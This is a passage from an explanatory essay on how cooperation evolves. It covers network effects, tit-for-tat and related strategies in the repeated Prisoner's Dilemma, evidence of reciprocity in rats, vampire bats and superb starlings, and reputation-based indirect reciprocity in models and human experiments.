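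Cooperation can survive on a grid of 40,000 players with four neighbours each. With b = 6 and c = 1, silent defectors win if thinking is very costly, so neighbours alone don't guarantee cooperation. But if thinking costs between about 14% and 26% of the gain from mutual cooperation, unconditional cooperators persist. The cost drives out deceivers, and silent defectors can't exploit conditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators can then do well beside conditional ones, because they avoid the cost of thinking.

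One weakness of the model is that deceivers bear the same cost as conditional cooperators. A habitual liar, who promises and defects without thinking, would not bear that cost, but the model includes no such player.

### Experiments on fixed networks

The models predict that people will cooperate more on a network with few links. The first large experiments did not find this. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* describes a game with 169 people on a 13-by-13 grid. Cooperation fell to a low level, but not to zero. Many players were defectors, fewer were cooperators, and a large group behaved like the conditional cooperators in public goods games.

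In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 people to play the game. Some played on a grid, and others on a network where a few players had far more neighbours than the rest, which some models predict should help cooperation. Cooperation ended up at the same level on both networks, and at a similar level in groups without any network. The researchers concluded that population structure matters little for human cooperation.

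Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, point out that most of these experiments had a b/c below the number of neighbours, so Ohtsuki's rule did not predict cooperation. Later experiments that satisfied the rule found more cooperation. This answers the objection that networks never help people cooperate, but it doesn't show that they help for the reason the models give.

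### Do people copy successful neighbours?

In most of these models, strategies spread because players copy neighbours who earn more, but people don't seem to do this. In the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, players were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had done so in the previous round, and they ignored their neighbours' earnings.

Players may have been right not to copy their more successful neighbours. Suppose that a cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit of b = 5 at a cost to itself of c = 1, and that four cooperators form a square on a grid of defectors. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and gets 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, while a defector next to the square gets 5. If the defector copies its more successful neighbour, its payoff falls to 5 − 4 = 1, because it now helps four neighbours and only one helps it back. If players instead choose the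 strategy with the highest payoff against their current neighbours, they always defect and the network has no effect. This is a problem only for models of human learning, because strategies that spread through offspring, as in plants or bacteria, don't require anyone to choose to copy a neighbour.

In a model by Dercole and colleagues, players don't copy successful neighbours. Instead, they occasionally switch to whichever strategy they expect to earn more over the next few rounds. Cooperators stop playing for a few rounds with neighbours who have defected, then try again. In simulations with 1,000 players, cooperation could spread from 1% of players to all of them if b/c was high enough, and the required b/c rose with the number of neighbours. Cooperation failed if players looked only one round ahead or if cooperators never withdrew. So something like Ohtsuki's rule can hold without imitation.

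### Networks that people can change

Outside the laboratory, people can also leave a bad partner permanently. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* models this. David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis tested the idea in 2011 with 785 people, who played in groups of about 20. Cooperation declined when the links between players were fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled them every round, or when players could rarely change them. It stayed high when players could change their links often, and they tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators.

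A defector in this experiment loses future partners, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. But this incentive works only if players know what others did in earlier rounds, which Nowak and May's players did not need to know.

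## Repeated encounters between the same individuals

A player who remembers what a partner did can find a new partner, or stay and stop helping until the partner helps again. A defector then gains in one round but loses in the rounds that follow. Biologists use the term direct reciprocity for helping those who have helped you. It doesn't require kinship or fixed neighbours. Partners can be paired at random, as in the basic model, provided the same two then meet several times.

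### When returning help pays

Suppose that after each round, two players meet again with probability w. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is ten rounds if w = 0.9. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever its partner did in the round before. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each expects a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets b once and then nothing. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives these totals for any four payoffs. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9 they are:

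| Total payoff to the row player | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − w) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| Always defect | b = 3 | 0 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a rare defector does worse than the others if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another meeting, w, must be greater than 1/3, so partners need to meet only slightly more than 1.5 times on average. A player that alternates between defecting and cooperating scores less against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat does under the same condition. At w = 0.9 it gets about 11 from a tit-for-tat partner, while two tit-for-tat players get 20 each. The condition, wb > c, looks like Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness.

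Unlike Hamilton's rule, reciprocity depends on how common helpers are. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player averages 21x − 1 and a defector 3x, so tit-for-tat spreads only if x is greater than 1/18, or about 5.6%. In general, the threshold is c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)], which is 50% at w = 0.5 and 0.5% at w = 0.99. The repeated game is thus a stag hunt, in which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable.

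Rare tit-for-tat players can overcome this barrier if they meet each other slightly more often than by chance. A tit-for-tat player earns 20 with another tit-for-tat player and −1 with a defector, while the surrounding defectors earn about 0. It does better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of its partners also plays tit-for-tat. Cousins (r = 1/8) would easily meet this requirement, although unconditional help between them would not spread at b = 3. Reciprocity could therefore have started through kin selection.

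The biologist Robert Trivers proposed this explanation of cooperation in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), using three examples: cleaner fish and their clients, the warning calls of birds, and people. In strict reciprocity, each partner could gain immediately by cheating, and the other responds to cheating by withholding help. Leimar and McNamara point out that the two animal examples do not fit this definition. A grouper that lets a cleaner fish swim out of its mouth may need cleaning again. A bird's warning call may cause a hawk to miss its prey and avoid the area, which benefits the caller. People were the only one of the three examples for which Trivers claimed that strict reciprocity is important.

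### The computer tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod recalls on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that it was the simplest of all the entries, and that it won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. Axelrod then invited Hamilton to work out what this meant for biology, and the two published their analysis in *Science* in 1981.

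Tit-for-tat won without ever outscoring a partner. It only copies the other player's moves, so it never defects more often than they do and can at best tie. It did well overall because it drew many partners into long runs of cooperation and lost little to the rest.

Axelrod's first tournament had only 14 entries, and he had shown participants preliminary results. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) describes a later study that ran 195 published strategies through thousands of tournaments under varied conditions. Strategies that had done well under Axelrod's conditions often did badly against more varied opponents. Successful strategies still returned cooperation, but they also adapted to their surroundings and, against Axelrod's advice, were "slightly envious".

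Leimar and McNamara criticize the biological side of the work more strongly. Axelrod and Hamilton listed a wide range of organisms that might use tit-for-tat, from cleaner fish to neighbouring birds, but offered no specific evidence and suggested no decisive experiment. A tournament also isn't evolution, because the entrants do not reproduce and the losers stay in until the end.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

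Tit-for-tat is not an ESS, because a player who always cooperates earns as much as everyone else in a population of tit-for-tat players. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become more common by chance, as Mouse did among Retaliators in the first model of animal fights. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a defector gets 30 from an unconditional cooperator and 3 from a tit-for-tat player, so defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than 63% of the population.

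Tit-for-tat players also handle mistakes badly. If one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a very long game with rare mistakes in both directions, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. They average (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1 per round, half of what they would get from steady cooperation.

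Generous tit-for-tat players sometimes overlook a defection. They cooperate after one with some probability q, so each retaliation has a chance of ending the quarrel. With q = 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two further defections on average. Generosity has a limit, however, because defectors profit from it. According to Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, cooperation is stable against defectors only if

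q < 1 − c/(wb).

With the values used here, the limit is again 63%, because a defector does equally well whether everyone forgives 63% of the time or 63% of the population always forgives.

Another way to deal with mistakes is win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (T or R), and otherwise switches. If one of two such players defects by accident, it gets T and defects again, while its partner gets S and switches to defection. Both then get P, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

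| Probability of cooperating after | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unconditional cooperators can't drift into a population of win-stay, lose-shift players if mistakes occur. A win-stay, lose-shift player that defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator gets the temptation payoff T and keeps defecting, so the cooperator falls behind.

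Win-stay, lose-shift players are poor at starting cooperation, though, because they try cooperating again after every round of mutual defection. A defector can exploit them every other round, earning a total payoff of 15.8 when w = 0.9. They spread among defectors only if they already make up about 56% of the population, while tit-for-tat players need 5.6%. This fits the common finding in simulations that tit-for-tat appears only temporarily but helps other cooperative strategies become established.

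### Why repetition does not settle the outcome

Many different agreements can be stable once players meet often enough. For example, everyone might cooperate only in odd-numbered rounds and defect for good against anyone who breaks this pattern. With w = 0.9, a player who follows the pattern expects about 10.5, while one who defects in the first round gets 3. The pattern is therefore stable, even though everyone would get 20 by cooperating every time. More generally, under the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue and each player gets at least the payoff for mutual defection.

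The condition w > c/b therefore determines when cooperation is possible, but not which equilibrium a population will reach. The equilibrium depends on how new strategies arise and spread, which researchers study mostly by simulation.

Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 100 players whose games continued with probability 0.999. New strategies were rare, and players tended to copy those who earned more. The population went through cycles in which strategies close to tit-for-tat invaded defectors, players drifted towards greater generosity, and defectors returned once generosity passed the limit. Players cooperated 98% of the time when b/c was 10 but only 52% when it was 3, although the condition for stability was easily met in both cases.

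These players compared average payoffs over all their games, which requires a lot of memory. When players instead judged a strategy only by the payoff from the last round, cooperation fell to 51% at b/c = 10 and 37% at b/c = 3. Remembering two or three recent payoffs brought cooperation back close to its original level.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that population size and the supply of new strategies make a large difference. In each generation of the model, every individual plays an endlessly repeated game with a few random partners. It then adopts a new random strategy with a small probability, called the mutation rate. Otherwise, it compares itself with another individual and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other earned more.

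A population of 100 individuals with a mutation rate of one in 10,000 stayed at low payoffs in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. A population of 1,000 with a rate of one in 100 reached the maximum payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma on the grid of games that Nowak tested. In populations of 1,000 or 10,000, cooperation remained high until the cost c was 99.7% of the benefit b, or 2.99 when b = 3.

The difference has two causes. Cooperation can emerge among defectors only once mutation has produced enough players who behave like tit-for-tat, which happens sooner if mutation is frequent. Cooperation usually collapses because the population drifts towards strategies that are too lenient. In a large population, frequent mutation slows this drift by maintaining many different cooperative strategies. In a population of 100, it has the opposite effect and shortens the periods of cooperation. Very high mutation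 rates, above about 5% in the population of 1,000, overwhelm selection and prevent full cooperation in populations of any size.

Players who remembered only the last round still fell short of the maximum payoff in many snowdrift games. In some of these games, players do best by taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. Populations often settled instead on stable but inefficient strategies in which one player kept the better role for a long time. Players who remembered two rounds reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games on the grid.

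It is uncertain how far this result applies to animals. A rate of one individual in 100 adopting a random new strategy each generation is plausible for people or animals that experiment, but very high for inherited behaviour. Mutation in Nowak's model is also biased towards strategies that cooperate almost always or almost never in a given situation, and evolution was much less efficient without this bias. The games never end, so w is effectively 1 and the condition w > c/b holds whenever b > c. The simulations do show that small populations and rare mutation contributed a lot to earlier failures to evolve cooperation at modest values of b/c.

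### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies, which guarantee a player a larger share of the gains than its partner gets. One such player cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after its partner exploited it, 0.5 after it exploited its partner, and never after mutual defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, its average payoff in a long game is exactly twice its partner's, whatever the partner does. The partner earns the most by always cooperating, which gives it 1.14 per round and the extortioner 2.29.

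Extortion is profitable only against players who give in. Two extortioners can't both get twice as much as the other, so they end up with nothing. An extortioner also gets nothing in the long run from a tit-for-tat player, who ensures that both earn the same. In a large population of extortioners, an unconditional cooperator would therefore earn 1.14 while everyone else earned about 0, so extortion can't stay dominant for long. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports that most well-known strategies act either as "partners" or as "rivals". Rivals never let the other player earn more than they do, while partners seek mutual cooperation and will accept earning less than the other player in some games.

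### What people do in repeated games

In theory, cooperation should unravel if players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) report in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that people do learn this when there are only two to four rounds. In longer games, they typically cooperate until three or four rounds before the end. In one online experiment, people played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and cooperation remained high until round eight. A player who thinks the partner might be a conditional cooperator has good reason to cooperate until near the end.

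People cooperate more when another round is more likely (higher w), as the theory predicts. They also cooperate more when cooperation has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to be a defector or a conditional cooperator. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires w to exceed 1/2, rather than the 1/3 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium, because at w = 1/2 tit-for-tat and defection do equally well when exactly 50% of players use tit-for-tat.

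The theory does less well at predicting which strategies people use. Evolutionary simulations often favour win-stay, lose-shift, but experiments provide little evidence that people use it. Most people seem to use tit-for-tat, constant defection, or a "grim" strategy of cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting for good. When experimenters add random mistakes, people become more lenient and look further back than the last round. Rossetti and Hilbe suspect that win-stay, lose-shift is hard to interpret because a player using it returns to cooperation only after both players have defected.

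Repetition could explain cooperation in one-shot games only indirectly, if people carry over habits from relationships that last.

### Norway rats

To show reciprocity in animals, a researcher has to show that an individual gives less to a partner because that partner gave it less. Experiments are the best way to do this, since the experimenter can decide which partners help.

*Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor* (Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky, 2012) reports an experiment with 14 female Norway rats. A rat could pull a stick to move a tray with an oat flake across a divided cage, where only its partner could reach the food. Each rat first spent seven minutes with a partner that either pulled food for it, typically about four times, or pulled none. Then they swapped roles. The rats pulled more often for partners that had helped them. The experimenters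 also varied the force needed to move the tray in five steps from 1 to 5 newtons, marked with symbols so that the rats could know the resistance in advance. As the resistance increased, the rats waited longer before first pulling for a partner that had not helped them, but not for one that had.

Kinship can't explain this, because the rats were unrelated. Copying is unlikely, because in earlier tests with the same apparatus, rats that were alone in the cage pulled equally often after either experience. The rats also weren't pulling out of habit, since they pulled much more often when they got the food themselves.

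But the rats had three months of training, and the researchers excluded those that did not learn to pull. The helpful and unhelpful partners also kept their roles throughout, so the experiment shows that rats return help but not that they gain by it. When partners had plenty to eat, rats pulled more for heavier ones. Heavier rats tend to be dominant, so some of this help may have been a way to avoid trouble.

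Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024), in *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, tested whether rats return help in a different form. Each rat was shut in a tube twice, once with a partner that opened the door and once with a partner that could not because the experimenters had locked it. Three hours after the second time, the rat met both partners at once, beside a food tray that two rats had to pull together. Rats made 48% more joint pulls with the partner that had freed them. In a second experiment without the tubes, rats pulled as often with unrelated cage mates as with their sisters.

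Engelhardt and colleagues mention two weaknesses. The unhelpful partners had no choice, so their behaviour didn't show whether they were willing to help. The helpful partners had also pulled the tray together with the rat after freeing it, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the rescue from those of the shared meal.

Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, review many more such experiments. In some, rats returned help after delays of up to six days. The rats seem to remember only how their last encounter with a partner went, much like tit-for-tat players. They also exchange grooming for food. Female rats are more helpful to a stranger after another rat has helped them, which biologists call generalised reciprocity, but they donate over 20% more food to a partner they know.

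Experiments have had mixed results. Leimar and McNamara note that rats often end up mostly not cooperating in experiments designed as repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one experiment, both rats cooperated in almost half the rounds, but their behaviour matched neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay, lose-shift. Blue jays did not learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did learn when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever their partner did. Researchers also do not know how much wild rats depend on returned favours.

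### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats live on blood and die within two to three days without a meal. A bat that has fed can regurgitate some blood for one that has not. This uses up part of the donor's meal and can save the recipient's life, so b is probably much larger than c. The bats also roost with the same companions for years, so they seem to meet both conditions for reciprocity.

Early studies of wild bats found that those that gave more blood to a companion also received more from it. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson then tested this in captivity, in experiments that Schweinfurth and Call describe. They removed one bat at a time from its colony, kept it without food for a day, returned it, and recorded which bats fed it. The hungry bats received blood mostly from companions that they had fed before. Past help predicted donations better than relatedness did, and bats also exchanged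 grooming for blood. When the researchers temporarily removed a bat's main companion, bats with more ties to unrelated companions received more food, so these ties work as insurance against losing a companion.

These results rule out kin selection as the whole explanation. The bats also don't seem to help just anyone after receiving help, so generalised reciprocity is unlikely. But the researchers chose which bat went hungry, not which bats had fed it in the past. If two bats share blood because they prefer each other's company, their donations will also match, even if neither would stop giving when the other did.

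This is hard to settle because bats don't match the amounts given and received from one occasion to the next, and the balance appears only over long periods. Schweinfurth and Call think that help strengthens a social bond, which can last for more than ten years, and that bats feed those they are bonded with. Such a bond could sustain cooperation as tit-for-tat does, but without the bats keeping count. Leimar and McNamara accept that some form of reciprocity may play a part, along with kinship and the choice of good partners, but they don't think the network of bats resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

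### Superb starlings

Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups of 7 to 60, with up to seven breeding pairs per group. Other members feed the chicks and defend the nest. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) covers nine groups over 20 years, or 40 breeding seasons, since the birds breed twice a year. The data include more than 12,000 observations of helping by 563 birds at 410 nests.

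The birds favoured relatives, with helping rates 76% higher when a helper's relatedness to a breeder was 0.19 instead of zero. But when helpers could choose between a relative's nest and a non-relative's nest on the same day, they helped the non-relative about 40% of the time. They also preferred particular non-relatives, which they would have no reason to do if they were helping only to keep the group large.

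Superb starlings move back and forth between breeding and helping, whereas in most birds that breed cooperatively, helpers may become breeders but breeders don't go back to helping. Of the 329 starlings whose whole lives Earl and colleagues knew, 73% changed roles more than once. This gives a breeder the chance to help a former helper. Earl and colleagues could have seen this happen in 528 pairs and saw it in 142, with an average of 272 days between help given and help received. Birds helped 242% more in pairs that reciprocated than in pairs that did not, and 169% more after accounting for relatedness.

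Courting future mates could not fully explain the helping, because about half of the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex. Help from a particular partner predicted a bird's helping better than the total help it had received from its group did, which counts against generalised reciprocity. Being in the same group did not explain the pattern either, because the analysis compared only birds that were present in the group and could have helped.

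Reciprocity can't explain all of the help, however. Females that stayed in the group where they hatched never bred there, so nobody could repay their help at the nest, yet 55% of it went to non-relatives. Larger groups survive better, which might explain this help. The pattern of reciprocity came mainly from birds that had joined from other groups.

The analysis also counted a pair as reciprocating if help went both ways at any time during the study, even when the help a bird received came after the help it was meant to explain. It therefore shows that some pairs help each other a lot, but not that a starling helps a partner because that partner helped it before, or stops when the partner gives nothing back, as a tit-for-tat player would.

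### How rare is reciprocity in animals?

Schweinfurth and Call list the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock among the many biologists who have resisted the theory. Leimar and McNamara report a review's conclusion that firm evidence for reciprocity in animal societies is rare and mutualism, pseudo-reciprocity and coercion matter more. They see a growing tendency to look for such alternatives.

Pseudo-reciprocity is the hardest of these to exclude. An organism invests in a partner because the partner will then benefit it as a side effect of looking after itself. Ants that feed on a plant's nectar attack the plant's enemies during their normal foraging, so the plant gains by feeding them. The ants gain nothing by cheating, so the plant doesn't need to watch for it. Similarly, a starling may gain from a neighbour's survival because a larger group is safer, even if the neighbour never helps at its nest.

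Partner choice is another alternative. Cleaner fish eat parasites off client fish but prefer the clients' mucus. Clients respond to being bitten by leaving or chasing the cleaner away. A cleaner that has other clients waiting can treat them differently from one that doesn't. Leimar and McNamara call this a biological market, and it doesn't require a long relationship between the same two partners.

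Alternative explanations have weakened some well-known examples of reciprocity. One experiment suggested that sticklebacks play tit-for-tat when two of them approach a predator together, but it isn't clear that the fish face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Experiments with pied flycatchers supported reciprocity between neighbours that mob predators. But parents with a nest nearby often start the mobbing, and birds that join later run less risk and gain themselves if the predator leaves. Many of the joiners belong to other species, so reciprocity would require them to track past help in a surprisingly sophisticated way.

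Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary take a position between the two camps. They think animals rarely keep strict tit-for-tat accounts, perhaps because real interactions seldom meet all the assumptions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But they also think that in most of the cases they examined, animals could gain by cheating and don't, so pseudo-reciprocity can't explain the cooperation. Schweinfurth and Call count them among the researchers who consider reciprocity widespread.

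Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *The reciprocity controversy*, Carter (2014) writes that the concept of reciprocity continues to cause confusion. Leimar and McNamara reserve the word for exchanges in which partners respond to cheating by withholding help. Schweinfurth and Call use it whenever the help each of two animals gives depends on what the other gives. Bats that feed their bonded companions meet the second definition more easily than the first.

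Some sceptics also argue that animals can't remember who gave what, when and how much. Even people made mistakes more than 20% of the time in one laboratory test that required them to keep track of ten partners. Schweinfurth and Call answer that animals don't need such records. A rat only has to associate a partner with a good or bad last encounter, and a bat only has to like those that have been good to it. This removes the objection that reciprocity is too difficult for animals, but it doesn't show that they use it.

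Earl and colleagues reply differently, arguing that most studies are too short to detect reciprocity. When they repeated their analysis on smaller parts of their data, three breeding seasons were enough to detect that starlings favour relatives, but detecting reciprocity took at least 27 seasons, or more than 13 years. After ten years of fieldwork, they would have found kin selection but not reciprocity. The estimated effect of reciprocity was still growing after 40 seasons. They also argue that evidence of kin selection or by-product benefits in a species is not evidence against reciprocity, because help must have evolved for some other reason before animals could begin to return it.

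This is a fair criticism of short studies that concluded reciprocity was absent. But it applies mainly to favours that animals return after months or years, and it explains less well why researchers have so rarely shown strict reciprocity in quick exchanges such as grooming. Long-term records also can't distinguish reciprocity from pseudo-reciprocity, because both predict that the same pairs will keep helping each other.

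An experiment could test for reciprocity by changing how helpful a partner appears to be. Something similar has been done with dwarf mongooses, which take turns watching for predators. When researchers played recordings that made particular animals seem to be on guard more often, the rest of the group groomed those animals more later that day. Starlings recognise each other by their calls, so Earl and colleagues suggest using recordings to simulate birds that are present but not helping. If starlings reciprocate, they should later help those birds less.

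## Reputation and help to strangers

Tit-for-tat players can respond only to how a partner has treated them. If they also know how the partner treated others, they can refuse a defector at the first meeting and help a stranger who has been generous elsewhere. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, and it doesn't require any two individuals to meet twice. When one individual helps or refuses another, a third who sees or hears about it forms an opinion of the first, and acts on that opinion if it later has a chance to help.

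### When a good reputation pays

Suppose everyone helps a partner unless they know that the partner refuses to help others, and that they know a partner's record with probability q. Each player gives once and receives once per round, so with b = 3 and c = 1 each earns b − c = 2. A rare defector pays nothing and gets help only from those who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. It does worse than the others if

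q > c/b,

which is one third here. If people know half of their partners' records, a defector earns 1.5. If they know only a fifth, it earns 2.4 and defection spreads. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* reports results consistent with a minimum of this kind in a different model.

Selective helpers can resist defectors under the same condition as tit-for-tat, except that the chance of knowing a partner's record replaces the chance of meeting again. The same substitution gives the share of the population that selective helpers must reach before they can spread among defectors. But both results rest on the assumption that players who refuse to help a defector keep their good reputation.

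### Why counting good deeds fails

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1998 model used a simple reputation called an image score. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) explains that a player's score rises by one point after each act of help and falls by one after each refusal, and that others help only players with a positive score. The score doesn't depend on whom the player refused, so refusing a defector lowers it as much as refusing a generous person.

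If people judge a player only by its last act, a player who refuses to help a defector saves 1, but with probability q the next potential helper knows about the refusal and withholds help worth 3. Refusing is therefore better only if q is less than 1/3, but reputation deters defectors only if q is greater than 1/3. So whenever people know enough about each other for reputation to work, each does better by helping defectors too. Unconditional helpers then replace the selective ones, and defectors can return.

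If someone refuses help by accident, the next person may refuse them in return and lose their own good reputation, which may lead to another refusal. Each refusal leads to another with probability q, so at q = 0.9 a single accident causes nine more refusals on average. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* notes that, according to later theoretical studies, image scoring does not stabilise cooperation once players make such errors.

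Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found that image scoring can sustain cooperation if players choose whom to help. In the model, cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles when players were paired at random, but was almost at its maximum when they could give to anyone in their group or to nobody. Players with this choice can avoid a defector and still keep a good score by giving to somebody else.

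### Norms that excuse a justified refusal

The other solution is to judge an act by the recipient's reputation. Under the economist Robert Sugden's "standing" rule, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help somebody in good standing. People can refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing their own good standing. Under the stricter rule of stern judging, helping someone with a bad reputation also counts as bad.

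| What the observer sees | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good person | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad person | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad person | Bad | Good | Good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all the simple norms of this kind and found eight, the "leading eight", that can maintain cooperation despite errors. Righi and Takács (2018) point out in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* that under all eight, helping someone with a good reputation is judged good and refusing to help them is judged bad. The norms differ in how behaviour towards people with a bad reputation is judged.

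These norms require a lot of information. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know the reputation of the person refused. That reputation may depend on whether the person's own earlier refusal was justified, and so on. In Righi and Takács's own simulations, in which 240 players on a network copied their most successful neighbours, stern judging always died out. They attribute this to its complexity, which easily traps players in cycles of misinterpretation. Tit-for-tat beat every form of indirect reciprocity as long as players remembered what each partner had done. Indirect reciprocity did well only when tit-for-tat was absent or its players had faulty memories.

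### When observers disagree

*Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* notes that many models assume everyone has the same opinion of a given person. But two people may have seen different acts, or one may have misread what happened.

Under stern judging, such disagreements spread. Suppose Anna thinks Carl is good and Ben thinks he is bad. If Dora refuses to help Carl, Anna condemns her and Ben approves; if she helps him, their judgments are reversed. Either way, Anna and Ben now disagree about Dora too. Disagreements therefore never resolve by themselves, and each new misunderstanding adds to them. Eventually people agree about others only half the time, as they would by chance, and each person refuses to help about half of those they meet. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff falls from 2 to 1. Image scoring doesn't have this problem, because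 two people who see the same act correctly always judge it the same way.

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) found in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* that cooperation does not require gossip or a public institution that assigns reputations, though either could make people's opinions of one another agree. In their model, people can look up several of a person's past acts and tolerate some bad ones. Looking at two acts and forgiving one bad one was enough to sustain cooperation, even when people judged by different norms. When the way of judging could itself evolve, selection favoured looking at several acts and tolerating some bad ones, but people typically did not evolve to use all the information available.

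Looking twice before condemning someone reduces both mistaken judgments and disagreements between observers. Suppose observers misread a generous person's acts 10% of the time, with independent errors. After one look, they wrongly condemn that person 10% of the time, and two observers disagree in 18% of cases. If they look twice and condemn only when both acts look bad, wrongful condemnations fall to 1% and disagreements to 2%. If observers misread defectors equally often, they correctly condemn them 81% of the time after two looks, compared with 90% after one.

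Forgiveness can also make occasional cheating profitable. If observers see every act correctly and care only whether a person helped, someone who helps five times out of six earns 2.08, while someone who always helps earns 2.

### Experiments with reputations

In a 2000 experiment described in Milinski's review, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested whether people reward a good record. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, and each student was a donor once and a receiver once in each of six rounds. After seeing all of the receiver's earlier decisions, the donor could pay 2 francs to give the receiver 4. The students knew that the receiver could never pay them back directly. In seven of the eight groups, receivers who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

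All participants in this experiment knew each other's records, so q was 1, while the condition required only 1/2 at these stakes. The experiment shows that people use reputations that are easy to see, but it doesn't show how well they would do with gossip and partial knowledge.

A later experiment tested which rule people use. In 23 groups of six, the researchers secretly added a player who always refused to give. Under the standing rule, refusing this player is justified and should not damage the refuser's reputation. But the other players penalised those who had refused this player almost as often as image scoring predicts. Those who had refused also gave more often to everyone else, apparently to make up for an expected loss of reputation. So people seem to use image scoring, although it does worse in theory. Milinski's explanation is that a score still works when some information is missing,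 because a person with 15 more good deeds than refusals keeps a positive score if an observer misses a few.

Other experiments tested whether people help in order to be seen helping. Dirk Semmann and colleagues gave each player two pseudonyms in a public goods game. Players used only one of the names again in a later giving game, in which others could reward them. They contributed much more under the name they would use again. In a similar experiment, groups that alternated between the two games kept contributing at a high level. Contributions collapsed after round 16, when the experimenters announced that there would be no more giving rounds.

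### Reputations in four Colombian communities

Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied reputations acquired in ordinary life among 496 adults in four rural communities in Colombia. Each participant saw photographs of the other adults in the community and played three games. In the first, they could keep coins worth roughly 5 to 8 US dollars in total or place them on other people's photographs. In the second, they could take coins already on the photographs. In the third, they could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce another person's earnings by 4,000. Participants also marked the people they considered especially generous or selfish. Nobody learned who had given to them, taken from them or punished them.

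The participants mostly gave to people they themselves considered generous (estimated correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 across the four communities). Giving was also mutual (correlations of 0.61 to 0.72), although nobody could see what the other had given. Redhead and colleagues take this as a sign that the games reflect how people treat each other in daily life.

Indirect reciprocity requires people to respond to someone's reputation in the community, beyond their own experience with that person. People whom many others called generous received more, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.66, after accounting for ties between individual pairs. They were also less likely to lose coins in the taking game. People with a selfish reputation were more likely to be punished in three communities, but others took more from them in only one.

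The study can't show that reputation caused the giving. The analysis did not control for kinship or wealth, and relatives may well give to each other and also call each other generous. Redhead and colleagues suspect that poor people seem selfish because they have little to give, and that some participants gave to the poor out of concern. In two of the communities, the people many called generous were also the people many called selfish. Opinions about the same person can therefore differ widely in a real community, as the models of private reputation assume.

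### Cleaner fish with an audience

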